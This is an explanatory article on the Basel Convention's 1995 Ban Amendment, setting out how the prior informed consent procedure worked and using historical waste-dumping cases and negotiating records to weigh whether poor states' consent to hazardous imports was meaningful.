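# The Basel Ban Amendment and whether poor states' consent to hazardous imports should count

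## What is the Basel Ban Amendment, and what rule did it replace?

The Basel Ban Amendment is a 1995 change to the Basel Convention, the 1989 treaty that controls movements of hazardous waste between states. It bans the states listed in Annex VII of the convention from sending hazardous waste to any state not on the list. Annex VII covers the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, as well as the members of the European Union and Liechtenstein. The amendment came into force on 5 December 2019 and binds only the listed states that have accepted it.

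Under the 1989 text, such a shipment could go ahead if the receiving government consented in writing and some other conditions were met. A listed state that has accepted the amendment must stop the shipment even if the receiving government wants the waste. Supporters of the ban argued, among other things, that consent from a poor, ill-equipped or corrupt government protected nobody.

### Hazardous waste and the price of getting rid of it

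Hazardous waste is, roughly, waste that can poison, burn, infect or explode. The legal definition is in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025), the consolidated treaty text on a United Nations portal. A waste counts as hazardous if it belongs to one of 45 categories in Annex I, such as clinical waste, waste oils or anything containing lead compounds, and has at least one dangerous property from Annex III, such as being corrosive, infectious or toxic over the long term. It also counts if the law of the exporting, importing or transit state treats it as hazardous. Household waste and some plastic and electronic waste form a separate class of "other wastes", which are subject to the consent procedure but not the ban.

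The price of safe hazardous waste disposal rose steeply in rich countries in the 1970s and 1980s. Kummer Peiry, in *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, written while she headed the treaty's secretariat, attributes the rise to stricter environmental rules and to residents who did not want waste sites near their homes. Puckett (1997), in *The Basel Ban*, a campaigner's history of the amendment, reports that the cost of landfilling a ton of hazardous waste in the United States rose from $15 in 1980 to $250 in 1989. Incineration in the United Kingdom could cost $10,000 a tonne. Poorer countries charged far less because their standards were lower and fewer people knew enough to object. Estimates for 1988 range from $2.50 to $50 a ton in developing countries, compared with $100 to $2,000 in the OECD.

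A trader who charged an American factory $250 to take a ton of waste and buried it abroad for $50 had $200 left for freight, fees and profit. Puckett describes waste as moving down an "economic gradient" of disposal costs unless the law stops it, and adds that debt and falling commodity prices gave poorer governments a reason to accept it. The incentive has persisted since the 1980s. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported in 2026 that the penalties for waste trafficking can be much lower than the possible profit on a single illegal shipment of electronic waste.

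Kummer Peiry points out, however, that even while the treaty was being negotiated, the vast majority of international waste transport took place between industrialised states, and that public debate widely ignored this.

### Prior informed consent

The 1989 Convention relied mainly on prior informed consent. A shipment may go only after the receiving government has been notified and has agreed in writing. Article 6 sets out the procedure, and the secretariat explains its stages more plainly in the Basel Convention's *Further resources*.

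The procedure begins when the exporter, or the firm that produced the waste, notifies the competent authority of its own state, the government office that handles such requests. That authority informs its counterparts in the state of import and in any state the waste will cross. The notification has 21 items, including the reason for the export, the composition of the waste, its hazardous properties, the route, the site where it will end up and the method of treatment there. One item is the information, including a technical description of the plant, that led the exporter to conclude that it had no reason to expect bad management. This information comes from the disposer, the firm that will be paid to take the waste or will profit from it, so the importing authority judges the plant partly on information from a firm with a financial interest in the shipment.

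The state of import then replies in writing to consent, consent with conditions, refuse, or ask for more information. Article 6 sets no deadline for this reply, and silence does not count as consent. Transit states have 60 days to reply. Without a reply, the waste may pass through a transit state only if that state has told the other parties in advance that it does not require written consent.

Besides consenting, the state of import must confirm that the exporter and the disposer have signed a contract specifying environmentally sound management of the waste. Article 6 does not require the importing authority to visit the plant and check that it can manage the waste this way.

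The state of export may let the shipment start only after it has received the written consent and confirmation of the contract. A movement document travels with the waste, and each person who takes charge of the load signs it. The disposer must report to the exporter and the exporting authority when the waste arrives and again when treatment is complete. If no report comes, the exporter or the authority must raise this with the state of import.

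One general notification and one consent can cover every shipment for up to twelve months when the same kind of waste goes regularly to the same disposer through the same customs offices. Even after consent, if a shipment cannot be completed under its contract and no sound alternative can be found, the state of export must ensure that the waste is returned, normally within 90 days. A shipment that rests on consent obtained "through falsification, misrepresentation or fraud" is illegal traffic, which the parties regard as criminal. Article 9, which contains this rule, does not mention bribery or economic pressure.

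### The exporter's own duties

Article 4 of the 1989 Basel Convention requires the importing state's consent to a waste shipment, and it also imposes duties that still apply once that state has consented. Puckett comes close to treating consent as sufficient when he describes the original Convention as a weak control regime based on prior informed consent. He may be right about how traders used the treaty, but his description is too narrow as an account of the text.

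The Convention's standard for handling waste is environmentally sound management, defined as "taking all practicable steps" to manage waste in a way that protects human health and the environment. Under Article 4(2)(e), a state must not allow an export if it has "reason to believe" that the waste will not be managed to that standard. Article 4(8) obliges each party to require that the waste it exports be managed soundly in the state of import or elsewhere. Under Article 4(10), the duty of the state where the waste arose "may not under any circumstances be transferred to the States of import or transit". The importing state's consent would therefore not excuse an exporting government that knew a site was leaking.

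Article 4(9) also allows a shipment only if the state of export lacks the capacity or suitable sites to dispose of the waste soundly and efficiently, if recycling or recovery industries in the state of import need it as a raw material, or if it meets other criteria that the parties agree on. The state of import, for its part, had to keep waste out if it had reason to believe the waste would be badly managed. On paper, both governments had to be satisfied with each shipment, and either could stop it.

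How much protection this gave depends on the words "reason to believe" and "practicable". An exporting authority that has heard of poisoned workers at a foreign smelter has reason to refuse, but one that knows only what is in the exporter's file may not, and Article 4 does not expressly require it to investigate. The definition also sets no fixed measure of "practicable", so a government could argue that steps it would demand at home are not practicable in a poorer country. The parties have approved many technical guidelines for particular kinds of waste, but Kummer Peiry notes that they are not binding.

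### Article 4A and Annex VII

The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* (2024), a British reprint of the certified wording, has three parts: a new paragraph in the preamble, a new Article 4A and a new Annex VII. The reason given in the new preamble paragraph is that movements of hazardous waste, "especially to developing countries", carry a "high risk" of falling short of environmentally sound management. Under Article 4, the exporting state had to judge each shipment and the plant receiving it. The amendment instead rests on a general judgement about a whole class of destinations, and Article 4A does not let the exporter rebut it by showing that a particular plant is good.

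Article 4A has two paragraphs, one on final disposal and one on recovery, though the Convention calls both "disposal". Final disposal means the fifteen operations in Annex IV A, which leave nothing useful behind, such as landfill, deep injection and incineration on land. Recovery means the thirteen operations in Annex IV B, which include recycling metals, regenerating acids and burning waste as fuel.

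Each party listed in Annex VII "shall prohibit all transboundary movements of hazardous wastes" bound for final disposal in "States not listed in Annex VII". Each listed party must also "phase out by 31 December 1997, and prohibit as of that date" movements of hazardous wastes to those states for recovery. The phase-out date had passed 22 years before the amendment came into force, so it no longer gives anyone extra time.

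The paragraphs still differ in which wastes they cover. The ban on exports for recovery covers only waste that is hazardous by the Convention's own categories and properties, while the ban on exports for final disposal also covers waste that is hazardous only under national law. The secretariat makes the same distinction in the Basel Convention's *Text of the Convention*. If a certain slag is hazardous under the importing state's law but not under the Convention's annexes, a listed state that has accepted the ban may not send it there for landfill but may still send it there for recycling with consent.

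The ban had to cover waste exported for recovery to have much effect. Puckett, using Greenpeace's records, reports that among known waste schemes with a stated destination, 36 per cent claimed some further use for the waste in 1980 to 1988, and 89 per cent did in 1993. He concedes that such data are anecdotal, but a ban on landfill alone would not have stopped most of the 1993 schemes.

Annex VII reads in full, "Parties and other States which are members of OECD, EC, Liechtenstein." The EC is now the EU. Membership is the only test, regardless of a state's income or the quality of its recycling plants, although Kummer Peiry noted in 2010 that state-of-the-art recycling facilities were becoming more available outside the OECD. The list determines which states must stop exporting and which destinations remain open to them. Trade between two listed states, or between two unlisted states, continues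 under the older rules.

### One shipment under both rules

Suppose a scrap dealer in an Annex VII state that has accepted the amendment holds 500 tonnes of crushed car batteries. A smelter in an African state that is also a party to the Convention offers to buy them and melt out the lead. The African state's environment ministry supports the sale because the smelter employs people and needs the metal. Under the Convention, lead and its compounds are category Y31 in Annex I, and "waste lead-acid batteries, whole or crushed" are entry A1160 in Annex VIII, which lists wastes that count as hazardous unless someone shows otherwise. Melting out the lead is operation R4, the recycling of metals, which is a form of recovery.

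Under the 1989 rules, the dealer notifies its own country's authority, which informs the African ministry. If the ministry refuses, the batteries cannot be shipped. If it consents and confirms the contract, the exporting authority must still refuse if it has reason to believe that the smelter will handle the lead badly. Otherwise, the shipment qualifies under Article 4(9) as raw material for a recovery industry and can go ahead. So if the exporting authority has no reason to refuse, the ministry decides whether the batteries are shipped.

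Under the ban, the exporting authority must forbid the export because the waste is hazardous, the destination is not in Annex VII, and the operation is recovery. The ministry's consent does not change that, nor would a better smelter or a stricter contract.

| The African ministry | The exporting authority | 1989 rules | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Any view of the smelter | No shipment | No shipment |
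| Consents | Has reason to expect bad management | No shipment | No shipment |
| Consents | Has no such reason | Shipment may go | No shipment |

The ban changes the outcome only in the last row, where the importing government has agreed and the exporting government knows of nothing wrong. Any defence of the ban has to explain why such a shipment should still be stopped, either because the importing government's consent or the exporting government's check is worth less than it looks.

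Sending the same batteries to an African landfill would have been harder even under the old rules. The exporting state could not have argued that the batteries were needed as raw material, and would probably have had to show that it lacked the capacity to deal with them soundly at home, which few rich states could easily do. The ban prohibits both shipments, the one to the landfill under the first paragraph of Article 4A and the one to the smelter under the second.

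The African ministry did not break the amendment's rules by consenting. The secretariat explains in the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* that the ban "is not crafted from the standpoint of the State of import" and does not expressly give such states rights or obligations. They may still prohibit imports altogether, and they must still keep out waste that they have reason to think will be badly managed. If the same batteries came from a state outside Annex VII, or from an OECD member that had joined the Convention but not accepted the amendment, the ban would not apply, and the ministry's consent would count as it did under the 1989 rules.

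## Which waste deals made people doubt that consent meant anything?

In the car battery example, the ban changed the outcome only where the importing government had agreed to the shipment. Doubts about such agreements grew largely out of deals that came to light in 1987 and 1988, before the Convention existed. Critics saw four defects in the consent to those deals. A government might have no real choice because of need (pressure), fail to understand the risk (ignorance), be unable to carry out the conditions it accepted (weak capacity), or be represented by an official who did not act for the people (corruption).

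In some of the best-known cases, the trader either never asked the government for consent or lied to it about the cargo. Those cases are evidence of smuggling and fraud, but they show little about how well governments judge waste that traders openly offer them.

### Deals that governments agreed to

The standard example of consent under financial pressure is Guinea-Bissau, one of the poorest states in Africa. According to Puckett, its government briefly agreed in 1988 to accept over 15 million tonnes of toxic waste for $600 million, four times its gross national product. The minister of trade and tourism said "We need money" to explain the decision.

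The tonnage and the sum match those in an earlier source, the European Parliament's *Entschließung zum Export giftiger Abfälle in die Dritte Welt* (1988). This resolution of 19 May on toxic waste exports describes a contract for three million tonnes a year over at least five years, at about $120 million a year. Over five years, that makes 15 million tonnes and $600 million, or $40 a tonne. "Four times" compares five years of payments with one year of national product. The Parliament also put the yearly payment above the yearly product, which would make the five-year total more than five times that product. On either figure, the government stood to earn roughly as much from waste each year as the whole economy produced. The Parliament took its figures from documents circulated by a European environmental federation, so they may not be independent of the campaigners' own.

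Reports differ on how far the deal went. The Parliament treated it as a signed contract and demanded its cancellation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nigeria Gets Tough on Toxic Dumping* reports that Guinea-Bissau cancelled a contract for 12 million tons, while the same newspaper's *Dumping on Africa* says it suspended negotiations over 15 million. Montgomery's teaching case on the affair, *Sustainable Development or Environmental Imperialism*, describes an offer that the government declined. He attributes the outcome to political pressure, especially from overseas, rather than to a finding that the risks outweighed the money.

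The government seems to have wanted the deal because it needed money, and to have given it up because of foreign opposition. The European Parliament considered the country's humid climate and marshy soil unsuitable for storing hazardous waste on a large scale, but none of these accounts shows what the ministry in Bissau knew about that. The minister's answer is good evidence of his motive, but it does not prove that he had no choice, since governments sell many things because they need money.

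Benin's government also signed a waste deal. According to Mandala Projects, a collection of case studies, it was desperate for hard currency and agreed in 1988 to store as much as 50 million tons of toxic waste over ten years for Sesco-Gibraltar, an Anglo-American company. Mandala Projects also describes an April 1988 story in the London-based *Africa Analysis* alleging that the government chose the town of Abomey as a site because it was the centre of opposition to the regime. If the story was true, the government could have agreed without any bribe, because it meant its opponents to bear the risk. Its signature did not show that the people at risk had agreed.

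The clearest case of ordinary corruption was in the Congo. The Los Angeles Times' *West's Waste Dumping Stirs Africa Controversy* reported that Congolese authorities arrested three top government officials and two other people for agreeing to import a million tons of industrial waste. Each stood to make $4 million over three years. If all five had collected, their combined private gain would have been $20 a ton, half of what Guinea-Bissau's government was to receive for each tonne. The arrests don't prove guilt, but a foreign exporter holding those officials' agreement would have appeared to have the state's consent.

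In Papua New Guinea, the proposed payments were official. Dixon's *Shady dealings surround PNG waste plant*, an article in an Australian activist newspaper, describes a Californian company's plan to import 600,000 tonnes of American toxic waste every month and burn it in a $38 million plant. The provincial government would receive $45 a tonne and the national government $15, a total of $36 million a month, nearly the price of the plant. The provincial premier supported the plan, and the national environment minister approved it as environmentally sound and economically viable. The two governments judging the plant's safety would therefore have earned more if it took more waste. Dixon's account gives reason to suspect that the government lacked the capacity to assess the plan, but it does not establish what the minister had examined before approving it.

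Other governments refused similar offers or changed their minds. A list in the FCO Hong Kong Department's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements* (1991), a British Foreign Office file, records that in 1987 Panama withdrew its approval for 250,000 tons of incinerator ash from Philadelphia. The exporter had presented the ash as material for roadbeds, and it would have gone into coastal wetlands. Suriname turned down two million tons of waste contaminated with PCBs, which are toxic, long-lasting industrial chemicals, after a heated public debate. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that a New York company had offered the Peruvian town of San Clemente schools, hospitals and roads in return for the right to dump ash nearby. Peruvian officials rejected the offer after protests. Poor countries, then, did not always accept such offers. Suriname and Peru refused after public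 argument, which can happen only if people hear about the offer in time.

### Waste under a false name

An Italian firm shipped waste to Koko, a small Nigerian port, without asking the Nigerian government. According to the Christian Science Monitor, it brought in 10,000 barrels between September 1987 and May 1988 with the help of corrupt port officials. *The Trafigura Case and the System of Prior Informed Consent* (Cox 2010), a law journal article, adds that a local farmer rented out his land for $100 a month, supposedly for storing fertiliser. The barrels contained PCBs and asbestos. *Regulating Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (Krueger 1996), an early assessment of how the Convention worked, names the firm as Jelly Wax and puts the cargo at almost 4,000 tons. The firm had labelled it as substances "relating to the building trade". Newspapers at the time called the waste radioactive,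 but neither Cox nor Krueger repeats that claim.

Nigeria did not consent to the waste at Koko. Corrupt port officials helped the cargo past the state, and the farmer who stored it did not know what it was and had no authority to consent for the country. The police later arrested thirteen people. The shipment would have been illegal traffic under the 1989 rules and would also be illegal under the ban.

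*The Toxic Divide*, a law review article (Paul 2025), traces the voyage of the *Khian Sea*, which left the United States in August 1986 with 15,000 tons of incinerator ash from Philadelphia. The Bahamas, its destination, refused to let it dock, as did the Dominican Republic, Honduras and Bermuda. After about 16 months at sea, the crew unloaded 4,000 tons on the west coast of Haiti as "topsoil fertilizer". When the Haitian government learned what the cargo was, it told the crew to reload the ash, but it was too late. The ship later arrived empty in Singapore, and under threat of legal action the captain admitted that the crew had dumped the rest in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans.

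The crew told the Haitian government that the incinerator ash was fertiliser, so Haiti's consent does not show that it misjudged the risk of ash. Four other governments had refused the ship, which makes the affair weak evidence that poor states cannot say no. It is strong evidence that a trader may lie after repeated refusals. The amendment might not have covered this cargo either, because it leaves out "other wastes", which include residues from burning household waste.

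Another load of Philadelphia ash reached Guinea, in West Africa. Newspapers at the time placed the dump there, though Cox places it in Guinea-Bissau and connects it with the *Khian Sea*. The Los Angeles Times' *Dangerous Elements Found in Ash Shipped From Philadelphia* described about 15,000 tons in a quarry on Kassa, an island off the capital, only yards from the sea. Local people said vegetation around the site had withered. According to Cox, the importing firm, part Guinean and part Norwegian, claimed the ash was raw material for bricks. According to the Los Angeles Times, Guinea said it had accepted the load at a fraction of the Western price and had arrested the Norwegian consul general as a middleman.

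The ash was falsely described, and Guinea had little capacity to test it. Once it was on the island, the Guinean authorities had to appeal for international help to assess the danger. A government that cannot analyse ash cannot check an importer's claims about it, whether the importer is lying or too optimistic. That is the best reason for counting some frauds as evidence about consent as well. Koko does not fit this pattern, because nobody there presented the cargo to an official who might have tested it.

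### One official's signature

Perhaps the most quoted judgement on the consent procedure came from the Italian waste trader Gianfranco Ambrosini, who appeared on Swiss television in March 1989, on the eve of the Convention's signing. He had just organised a shipment from Italy to Djibouti, and El Temps (1990), a Catalan magazine, listed him with the firm Intercontract among Europe's main carriers of toxic waste. Puckett reports that Ambrosini scorned the treaty, saying that getting one government official's signature was no problem compared with the other hurdles he faced.

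Puckett's only source for the remark is a Greenpeace delegate who was a guest on the same programme. Puckett adds that Ambrosini "was later proved correct" but gives no particular signature as proof. The Djibouti shipment is weak support for the boast. A 1988 European Parliament resolution mentioned 2,000 barrels of dangerous waste from Italy that had gone to Djibouti, Venezuela, Syria and Greece in turn. By May 1988 they were back in Italy, on the freighter *Zanoobia* off Carrara. If these were Ambrosini's barrels, as seems likely, any signature he obtained in Djibouti did not get them disposed of there.

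Even if Ambrosini said exactly what Puckett reports, it is unclear whether he meant that officials sign because they are bribed or because they don't understand the form. Krueger gives firmer evidence of a lack of understanding. An official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to follow notices about toxic chemical shipments to Africa and found that the responsible authorities either did not have the notice or could not understand its implications and act on it. These shipments were chemicals, not waste, but the system depended on the same kind of notice reaching the same kind of office.

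### The *Probo Koala*

The *Probo Koala* affair of 2006 is the only one of these scandals that happened while the Convention was in force, and Cox uses it to ask whether prior informed consent is "a broken system". Trafigura, a commodities trader, had bought coker naphtha, a cheap, sulphurous petroleum product, and had it washed with caustic soda on the chartered tanker *Probo Koala* so that it could go into petrol. The washing left a toxic residue containing sulphur compounds and phenols.

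The ship reached Amsterdam in early July 2006, where the port's waste service agreed to treat the residue for about 30 euros a cubic metre, or about 17,000 euros in total. After unloading it, the service found the residue more toxic than it had been led to believe and raised the price to between 600 and 900 euros a cubic metre. Trafigura refused to pay the new bill of at least 330,000 euros, and the residue went back on board. Estonia turned the ship away, and it sailed on to West Africa. On 19 and 20 August, a recently certified local company, Compagnie Tommy, unloaded the residue at Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, for $35 a cubic metre, or about $18,000. The company dumped the residue at night at around 17 open sites, many of them close to homes.

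About 100,000 people sought medical help. Cox reports up to 12 deaths, and Paul gives an official estimate of 15. Trafigura settled with the Ivorian government for $198 million in 2007, and later settled a claim brought in London by about 31,000 people. In July 2010 a Dutch court fined the company €1 million for offences connected with the illegal export of the waste.

Cox says that nobody followed the consent procedure for either the delivery to Amsterdam or the discharge at Abidjan. The shipping papers described the residue as ordinary tank washings, which come under a separate treaty on pollution from ships. No Ivorian authority had examined and approved a notification under the Convention. The case therefore shows evasion, but it doesn't show how a poor government decides when an exporter gives it the facts.

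The Abidjan case is not good evidence for bans either. European Community law already prohibited exports of hazardous waste to developing countries that were parties to the Convention, as Cox records in a footnote. Côte d'Ivoire had also joined the Bamako Convention, an African treaty that forbids hazardous waste imports from non-members. The residue still reached Abidjan in 2006, when both prohibitions were in force. The clearest chance to stop it came in Amsterdam, where the port service had analysed samples and knew that the papers were false, but let the ship leave without any assurance about where the waste would go. Estonian and Nigerian authorities had warning of the cargo but no duty to act on it.

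Cox nevertheless draws six criticisms of prior informed consent from the affair:

1. One general notification can cover many shipments, whereas the Bamako Convention requires a notice for each.
2. The exporting side relies on what the importing side tells it about the plant, and no one has to check independently.
3. Low-income states often lack the laws, laboratories and staff to assess a proposal, and may wrongly think a local plant adequate.
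4. Nothing ensures that the receiving plant has been through a sound environmental impact assessment.
5. The procedure assumes well-informed partners of equal standing, when it may be unclear whether a central ministry, a local official or a private firm is really the one consenting.
6. No working system makes anyone pay for damage. A protocol on liability, adopted in 1999, had ten of the twenty ratifications it needed in 2010.

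The Abidjan case bears directly on the third and sixth arguments. The port lacked suitable reception facilities, the contractor was new to the work, and compensation came through separate settlements and lawsuits in several countries. The other four arguments rest mainly on the text of the treaty and on earlier legal writing, and would be just as strong without the *Probo Koala* case. Cox accepts that the incident was exceptional in many ways, but argues that a robust system must cope with exceptions. He thinks neither "a simplistic notification system nor a symbolic blanket ban" will be enough to protect health and the environment.

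### How often governments refused

Individual scandals don't show how many offers governments received or how they usually answered. Greenpeace, which was campaigning for a ban, kept the fullest record of proposed and actual deals to send hazardous waste from OECD countries to the rest of the world. Puckett and Krueger both published yearly totals based on this record.

| Year | Puckett | Krueger |
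|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 76 | 69 |
| 1990 | 118 | 106 |
| 1991 | 113 | 98 |
| 1992 | 285 | 268 |
| 1993 | 146 | 126 |
| Total | 738 | 667 |

Neither explains the difference, though Puckett took his 1989 figure from an older Greenpeace inventory. The figures count deals, not tonnes, so a trader's unanswered offer counts as much as a ship unloading drums. Puckett reads them as proof that the trade "continued unabated" after the Convention was signed. The peak in 1992, the year the Convention came into force, fits that reading, but it also fits the shift toward Eastern Europe after the fall of the Berlin Wall, which Puckett describes. Of 338 documented exports to Eastern Europe before 1994, 215 came from Germany. The count could also have risen because more people were looking for waste deals.

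Krueger examined Greenpeace's records for 1970 to 1990, when no global consent procedure was in force but governments could already refuse any waste they knew about. Developing countries rejected 78 of the 103 proposals they received, and waste crossed a border in only 16 cases. In eight of these the importing country found the waste and sent it back, in two the shippers dumped it at sea, and in five they dumped it unsafely against the importing government's wishes. In none of the outcomes Krueger lists did a government agree to the waste and its people then suffer harm. Greenpeace held that the known cases were a small part of the total and that the consent procedure was a rubber stamp. Montgomery disputed this in a separate article on the same data, taking the many refusals as a sign that consent worked quite well.

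Krueger found a different pattern for 1989 to 1993. Of 667 schemes, 278 (42 per cent) ended in a shipment for disposal or recycling. Importing states rejected 135 (20 per cent), and exporting states stopped or took back 75. The remaining 179 were still plans, had been abandoned, or had no known outcome.

Refusals fell from three in four to one in five, but Krueger does not conclude that governments' resistance had collapsed. The first figure covers countries below a certain income, and the second covers every country outside the OECD. Traders were by then presenting most waste as material for recycling, which governments have more reason to want. The number of states with import bans also rose from 33 just before the Convention's adoption to over 100 by 1995, so many of the states most likely to refuse no longer had to answer proposals one by one. Krueger also thinks better information may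 have allowed governments to accept some proposals that they would once have rejected outright. His data cannot separate these explanations, and he calls the validity of developing countries' consent "uncertain".

### From scandals to ordinary consents

The Congolese arrests make it hard to maintain that an official's signature always represents the state's decision, but they don't show how often it fails to. Showing that many consents are corrupt, let alone most, would require knowing how many officials signed honestly, and nobody was counting them. The 278 completed schemes in Krueger's figures would be the natural place to look. Greenpeace found bad conditions at a number of foreign recycling plants, but it chose the plants as a campaigner looking for abuses, and no one drew a fair sample.

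The famous cases could make consent look either worse or better than it usually was. Publicity helped to stop several of the deals described here, so these cases are famous partly because someone exposed them. Newspapers would not have covered a routine load of metal scrap for a competent smelter, or a bad load sent to a place with no reporters or campaigners. Governments' own records did not fill the gap. According to the Los Angeles Times, the EPA's inspector general reported in 1988 that the agency did not know how much waste American firms were sending abroad or which exporters had failed to give notice.

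Nearly all the deals also date from before 1992, so they show what traders and governments did without the Convention's rules, but not whether those rules would have failed. Krueger's findings about the first years of the consent procedure justify doubt more than any of the ships do. By March 1996, only 65 of the 101 parties had registered an authority to receive notifications. The other 36 had no listed office to answer an exporter, which is a basic lack of capacity even where there was no scandal.

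Krueger proposed that importing states reply on a standard form that named the deciding authority and gave its reasons, and that the Convention's secretariat receive a copy of every notification and reply. This would at least have let someone compare what governments agreed to with what they turned down. Developing countries had asked for much the same during the negotiations, in drafts that required parties to report all notifications and responses to the secretariat. The United States and other industrialised countries objected that this would waste the secretariat's resources, and the final text left the requirement out.

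## How was the ban adopted, and whom does it bind today?

Developing countries suffered a small defeat in the 1989 negotiations when the negotiators left out a duty to report notifications. They also failed to get a ban on rich states exporting hazardous waste to poor ones. The negotiators worked by consensus, so any one country could block a proposal. According to the Basel Action Network's *Country Status* (2026), a table of ratifications with notes by the campaign group that Puckett directs, the United States and some other developed countries blocked successive versions of the ban. When the conference adopted the Convention without a ban, the African states walked out, refused to sign and said they would write their own treaty.

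### Regional import bans

The first substitute came within nine months, in December 1989, when a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states concluded the Lomé IV Convention with the European Community. Puckett reports that the treaty forbade the Community to export nuclear or hazardous waste to these states, and that they agreed to prohibit such imports from any country. The treaty bound both exporters and importers, but the only exporters it bound were European.

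The African treaty followed in January 1991 at Bamako, Mali. The Bamako Convention bans imports of hazardous waste, radioactive waste, and products that a state has banned or withdrawn for health or environmental reasons. Puckett dates its entry into force to 1996, but the Basel Action Network's later table gives 22 April 1998, probably correcting an early mistake. The convention now has 28 parties, about half the states of Africa. Six Central American countries agreed on a similar import ban in December 1992. On 16 September 1995, six days before the Basel parties adopted the Ban Amendment, the South Pacific Forum adopted the Waigani Convention, which bans Pacific island states from importing hazardous waste from outside the region and forbids Australia and New Zealand to send them any.

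A government that bans imports still decides for itself, but it refuses once, in advance, instead of judging each offer. The global ban that many of the same governments wanted would take that decision away from them. Puckett argued for the global ban on practical grounds, because traders moved on as each region closed, from Africa to South America and the Caribbean, then to Eastern Europe and Asia. He wrote that import bans served "merely to annoy a charging bull" unless exporting countries imposed penalties.

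### Piriápolis, 1992

The parties to the Basel Convention first met in December 1992 in Piriápolis, Uruguay. The Group of 77 (G77), the UN negotiating bloc of developing countries, asked for a total ban on exports of hazardous waste from OECD to non-OECD countries. Puckett quotes the head of the Indian delegation, A. Bhattacharjya, who reminded the industrialised countries that they had asked poorer ones to protect forests and give up CFCs for the global good. Now, he told them, "keep your own waste".

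The conference settled on a compromise, Decision I/22, and accounts of it differ. Puckett describes a partial ban, covering exports that were not going to be recycled. According to Hansard (1992), a British environment minister told Parliament that the conference had *requested* industrialised countries to prohibit exports for disposal and developing countries to prohibit imports. The minister said shipments for recovery could continue under the Convention's ordinary rules, at least until the conference took further action. The minister's wording is probably more accurate. The British government disliked a total ban and had reason to play the decision down, but the preamble of the Basel Convention's *Decision III/1* (1995) also recalls only that "a request was made" at the first meeting.

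The same parliamentary answer shows a split in Europe. Britain, speaking for the European Community, defended a new regulation that would ban most exports for disposal and control exports for recovery. Britain added that Denmark, when it took over the Community's presidency, would press for a ban on waste exports to all developing countries.

### Geneva, March 1994

The second conference opened in Geneva with three proposals to consider. *A Victory for Environment and Justice* (Puckett and Fogel, 1994) describes them, and was written for Greenpeace, which lobbied for the ban throughout the week. The G77 wanted a total ban, and Denmark wanted one by 1995. The European Union proposed banning exports for final disposal but allowing exports for recycling to developing countries that had put themselves on a published list of willing importers.

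The European list would have kept consent as the test, but the governments whose consent it relied on rejected it. Bakary Kante of Senegal called the proposal "a mixture of nonsense". Miguel Araujo of El Salvador asked why a ban was so difficult if, as industrial countries said, only 1 per cent of the OECD's hazardous waste went to non-OECD states. But if the trade was that small, so was the problem, unless 1 per cent of a very large amount is enough to poison many places.

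The G77 agreed in the first hours to accept no exceptions. Their chairman, Devanesan Nesiah of Sri Lanka, told the conference that only the starting date was open to negotiation and that the group would call a vote if necessary. Two thirds of the parties could carry a vote. China asked to co-sponsor the G77 proposal on the first day, and on the second, ten Central and Eastern European states, including Poland, Hungary and Ukraine, supported a total ban. All three proposals used the term "non-OECD" rather than "developing" countries, partly so that the ban would protect these states too.

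Puckett and Fogel name seven main opponents: Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, which took part in the negotiations although it was not a party. Denmark had already won over the other Nordic states, and the rest of the European Union gave way during the week, starting with the Netherlands. Italy then offered a new text that borrowed language from the other proposals, which let the remaining governments change sides without openly adopting the G77's position. By Thursday ten of the twelve member states supported it, and Germany and Britain, which had been outvoted, then followed.

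Puckett and Fogel also claim that the European Commission had threatened member states with legal action if they supported a ban. They offer no document for this, and they were not neutral, calling the ban's opponents the "Sinister Seven". But the outcome they describe matches *Decision II/12*, which prohibited exports from OECD to non-OECD states immediately for final disposal, and from 31 December 1997 for recycling or recovery. The opponents' main gain was the delay for recycling and recovery.

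The decision also kept a remnant of the European list. Until the end of 1997, non-OECD states without an import ban could keep accepting waste for recycling, but they were supposed to tell the secretariat which wastes they would take, in what quantities, by what process, and where the residues would end up. The conference was asking them for the kind of considered, specific consent that the ban would make irrelevant less than four years later.

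### The amendment of 1995

Opponents now argued that a conference decision could not bind anyone unless the parties wrote it into the treaty. Some supporters disagreed. Brazil told the next conference that decisions were as binding as the Convention itself, and Malaysia said it considered Decision II/12 binding on all parties. The parties nevertheless took up an amendment, so supporters had to win the ban twice, as Puckett puts it.

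The ban's critics had eighteen months between the conferences to campaign against it. Puckett reports that Australia sent missions to India, South Korea, the Philippines, Malaysia, South Africa, Japan and China to discuss trade in waste. He also quotes leaked US State Department memos. In one, the writer welcomed the news that Senegalese trade and industry officials were worried about the ban's effect on trade and development, and that a Senegalese business body meant to put up $150,000 for a seminar on the ban. The seminar took place in Dakar in March 1995, and according to Puckett, no non-OECD government spoke against the ban there.

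Senegal's Kante had been one of the ban's leading advocates in 1994 and presided over the conference that adopted the amendment. Officials in two parts of Senegal's government wanted opposite things, so an exporter asking for the country's consent might have received a different answer depending on which office handled the request.

The third conference met in Geneva from 18 to 22 September 1995. Puckett writes that India, Brazil, South Korea and the Philippines, which then chaired the G77, suddenly began to argue against the ban, and that about 30 Indian industrialists wore badges reading "Recycle Now". He credits the European Union, along with speeches by Denmark, South Africa and Indonesia, with saving the ban. The official record, the Basel Convention's *Decisions and Report Adopted by the Third Meeting of the Conference* (1995), is less specific. It reports that "many" representatives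 strongly supported a ban that included recycling, "some" wanted it to cover final disposal only, and "a few" thought the recycling part premature. The European Community, whose members had resisted a ban until the last days of the 1994 conference, had submitted its own amendment.

After adopting the amendment, delegations put their views on record, and these fit Puckett's list only in part:

- Brazil supported writing Decision II/12 into the Convention but thought an amendment desirable only if the decision was "perfect", and wanted a definition of hazardous waste finished by September 1997.
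- South Korea, not yet an OECD member, stressed the sovereign right of the importing country.
- The Philippines supported the amendment, and India made no recorded statement on it.
- Sri Lanka, whose delegate had led the G77 the year before, joined the consensus with some reservations.
- Costa Rica reserved its position because it found the amendment too narrow. The text left out wastes that only national law defines as hazardous.

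A delegation may well argue against a text in a working group and then praise it in the closing session, so the official report does not refute Puckett. It does show that developing countries had doubts, some about their freedom to import and some about gaps in the protection.

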